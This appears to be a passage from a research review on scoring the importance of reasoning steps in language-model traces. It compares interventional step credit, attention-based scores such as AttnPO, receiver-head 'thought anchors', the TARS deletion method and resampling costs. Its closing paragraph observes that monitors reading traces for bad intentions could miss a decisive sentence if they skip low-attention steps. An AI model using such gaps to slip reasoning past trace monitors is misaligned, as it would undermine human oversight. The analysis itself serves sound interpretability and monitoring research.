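Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, changed the model instead of the text. They argue that a model can recover from an edit to the text if it regenerates the later steps, and that if those steps are kept, they may still contain the deleted information.

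To score a step, they first take the trace up to just before it and ask the model to answer immediately. They then train a separate copy of the model to make that step less likely, while keeping its predictions on other traces as unchanged as possible. The step's *interventional step credit* is the size of the change in how confident the copy is in the same early answer:

credit = | average log probability of the answer, original model − average log probability of the answer, trained copy |

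The step never appears in the text during this measurement. Li and colleagues assume that a model has partly worked out its next step, and what follows from it, before writing anything. If training away that step also affects the answer, they infer that the answer depended on the computation behind the step.

To check that the training hadn't just damaged the models in general, the researchers tested them on 25 unrelated problems. Copies that had unlearned high-credit steps did about as well on these as copies that had unlearned low-credit ones, but they changed their answers to the original problem much more often.

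The method has two weaknesses. It uses an answer from early in the reasoning, which may differ from the trace's final answer. The score also has no sign, so a step that made the model more confident in a mistake counts the same as one that helped.

Training a copy of the model for every step also takes a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues did it for 1,000 traces, labeled the top 40 percent of steps as important, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels from the text. Its predictions give a score that can stand in for the intervention. Like Du and colleagues' judges, the predictor can only succeed as far as a step's importance is evident from the text.

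### An attention score tested by removal

Li and colleagues also compared their credit with an attention score. They took 50 correct traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and removed a growing share of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring. The model then had to answer from the remaining steps, without the one that stated the answer.

The researchers ranked the steps by credit, by the attention score from AttnPO (a method for training models to reason more briefly), and by the model's uncertainty as it wrote each step. Using credit to choose which steps to remove generally preserved accuracy best, especially when the researchers removed a large share of the trace. The attention score was a poorer guide than credit to which steps the model could do without.

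This is direct evidence against one attention score, though it comes from a small sample and a single model. It is also limited evidence about receiver heads, which AttnPO's score doesn't use in the same way. The test removed the lowest-scoring steps first, so it shows whether a score finds dispensable steps. A perturbation curve is a better test of whether a score finds the one decisive step, because that depends on the top of the ranking.

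The attention score worked much better as a training signal. The table shows average accuracy and response length on six sets of math problems for two sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen. All three training methods reward short, correct answers, and the last two also use a score to treat steps differently.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5%, 7,754 tokens | 69.4%, 6,557 tokens |
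| Length penalty only | 62.2%, 4,046 tokens | 73.7%, 4,233 tokens |
| Attention score (AttnPO) | 61.8%, 3,114 tokens | 73.1%, 2,922 tokens |
| Interventional step credit | 62.9%, 3,319 tokens | 73.9%, 2,491 tokens |

On the smaller model, the two step scores led to almost the same result. On the larger one, credit gave shorter responses and slightly higher accuracy. The methods also differ in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the score. But it suggests that a score that is often wrong about individual steps can still be useful when training averages it over thousands of traces.

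### Attention as the definition of importance

Some researchers skip the causal test and equate high attention with importance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes TARS, a method that deletes thought anchors from a model's traces before anyone else can train a copy of the model on them. TARS finds the anchors by their receiver-head scores, and deletes doubts, plans and self-checks first. The argument that these sentences are influential comes from *Thought Anchors*.

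The researchers first checked whether a model trained on another model's traces picks up the same anchors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on traces from the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then ran both models on 128 of the traces and scored the sentences using each model's own receiver heads. On competition mathematics, the Spearman correlation between the two models' scores was 0.70 before training and 0.78 after it. The number of sentences that appeared in both models' top five also rose, from about 2.5 to 2.9.

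The researchers conclude that the copy inherits the thought anchors. But they compare attention scores with other attention scores, so this comparison includes no causal check. It shows that the copy came to attend to the text a little more like the original model.

The starting figure of 0.70 is more informative because it shows that attention scores from two models of different families agreed closely on which sentences attract attention before either model had learned from the other. Attention and resampling agree at only 0.22 within a single model. As with the agreement between heads, a shared bias could explain the agreement between models as easily as importance could, so it is poor evidence that attention tracks influence.

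Even if students learn less from traces without the anchors, that wouldn't show that the anchors influenced the original model. Removing any sentence leaves them less to learn from, so the relevant comparison is with removing the same number of other sentences.

### When a weak correlation is enough

A weakly correlated score can be good enough for choosing which sentences to test, as long as the causal test is then run. Suppose attention and resampling scores correlate at the published 0.22 and both follow bell curves. In a trace of 144 sentences, the quarter with the highest attention would contain about four of the ten most influential sentences, compared with 2.5 by chance.

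For ordinary resampling, this gain is smaller than it looks, because each set of rollouts serves two neighboring sentences. Resampling a whole trace takes 145 sets, but resampling ten scattered sentences may take 20. The top ten sentences by attention include about 1.4 of the ten most influential. Using the same 20 sets on any unbroken stretch of 19 sentences would find about 1.3.

Shortlisting is more useful when a test has to treat each sentence separately, as repeated resampling does. It helps even more when blocking pairs of sentences, because testing only pairs from the top quarter would take 630 readings instead of 10,296.

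Du and colleagues' results suggest another way to use fewer rollouts, without attention scores. If the probability of the final answer stays level for long stretches and then jumps, a researcher could sample at every twelfth sentence and search only the interval where the probability changed. For a trace with one jump, this would take about 17 sets of rollouts instead of 145. It would miss changes that cancel out within an interval, and it wouldn't help when the probability changes gradually, as it did for 59 percent of the small model's wrong answers with the reasoning mode on.

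A weak correlation can also be enough for comparing groups of sentences, such as plans and calculations. Averaging over many sentences reduces random error, but it doesn't remove systematic bias, such as the attention score's tendency to be higher for short sentences.

The agreement between attention scores and causal tests is too weak to identify the sentence that decided an answer. Under the same assumptions, the most influential sentence would be in the top quarter by attention a little less than half the time. The agreement is also too weak for creating labels that other researchers will treat as the truth, because errors in the attention scores would carry over into their results.

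The riskiest use of attention scores is to dismiss a step because it received little attention. The most influential sentence would fall in the bottom half of the attention ranking more than a quarter of the time, and someone who reads traces for signs of bad intentions but skips that half would then miss it.
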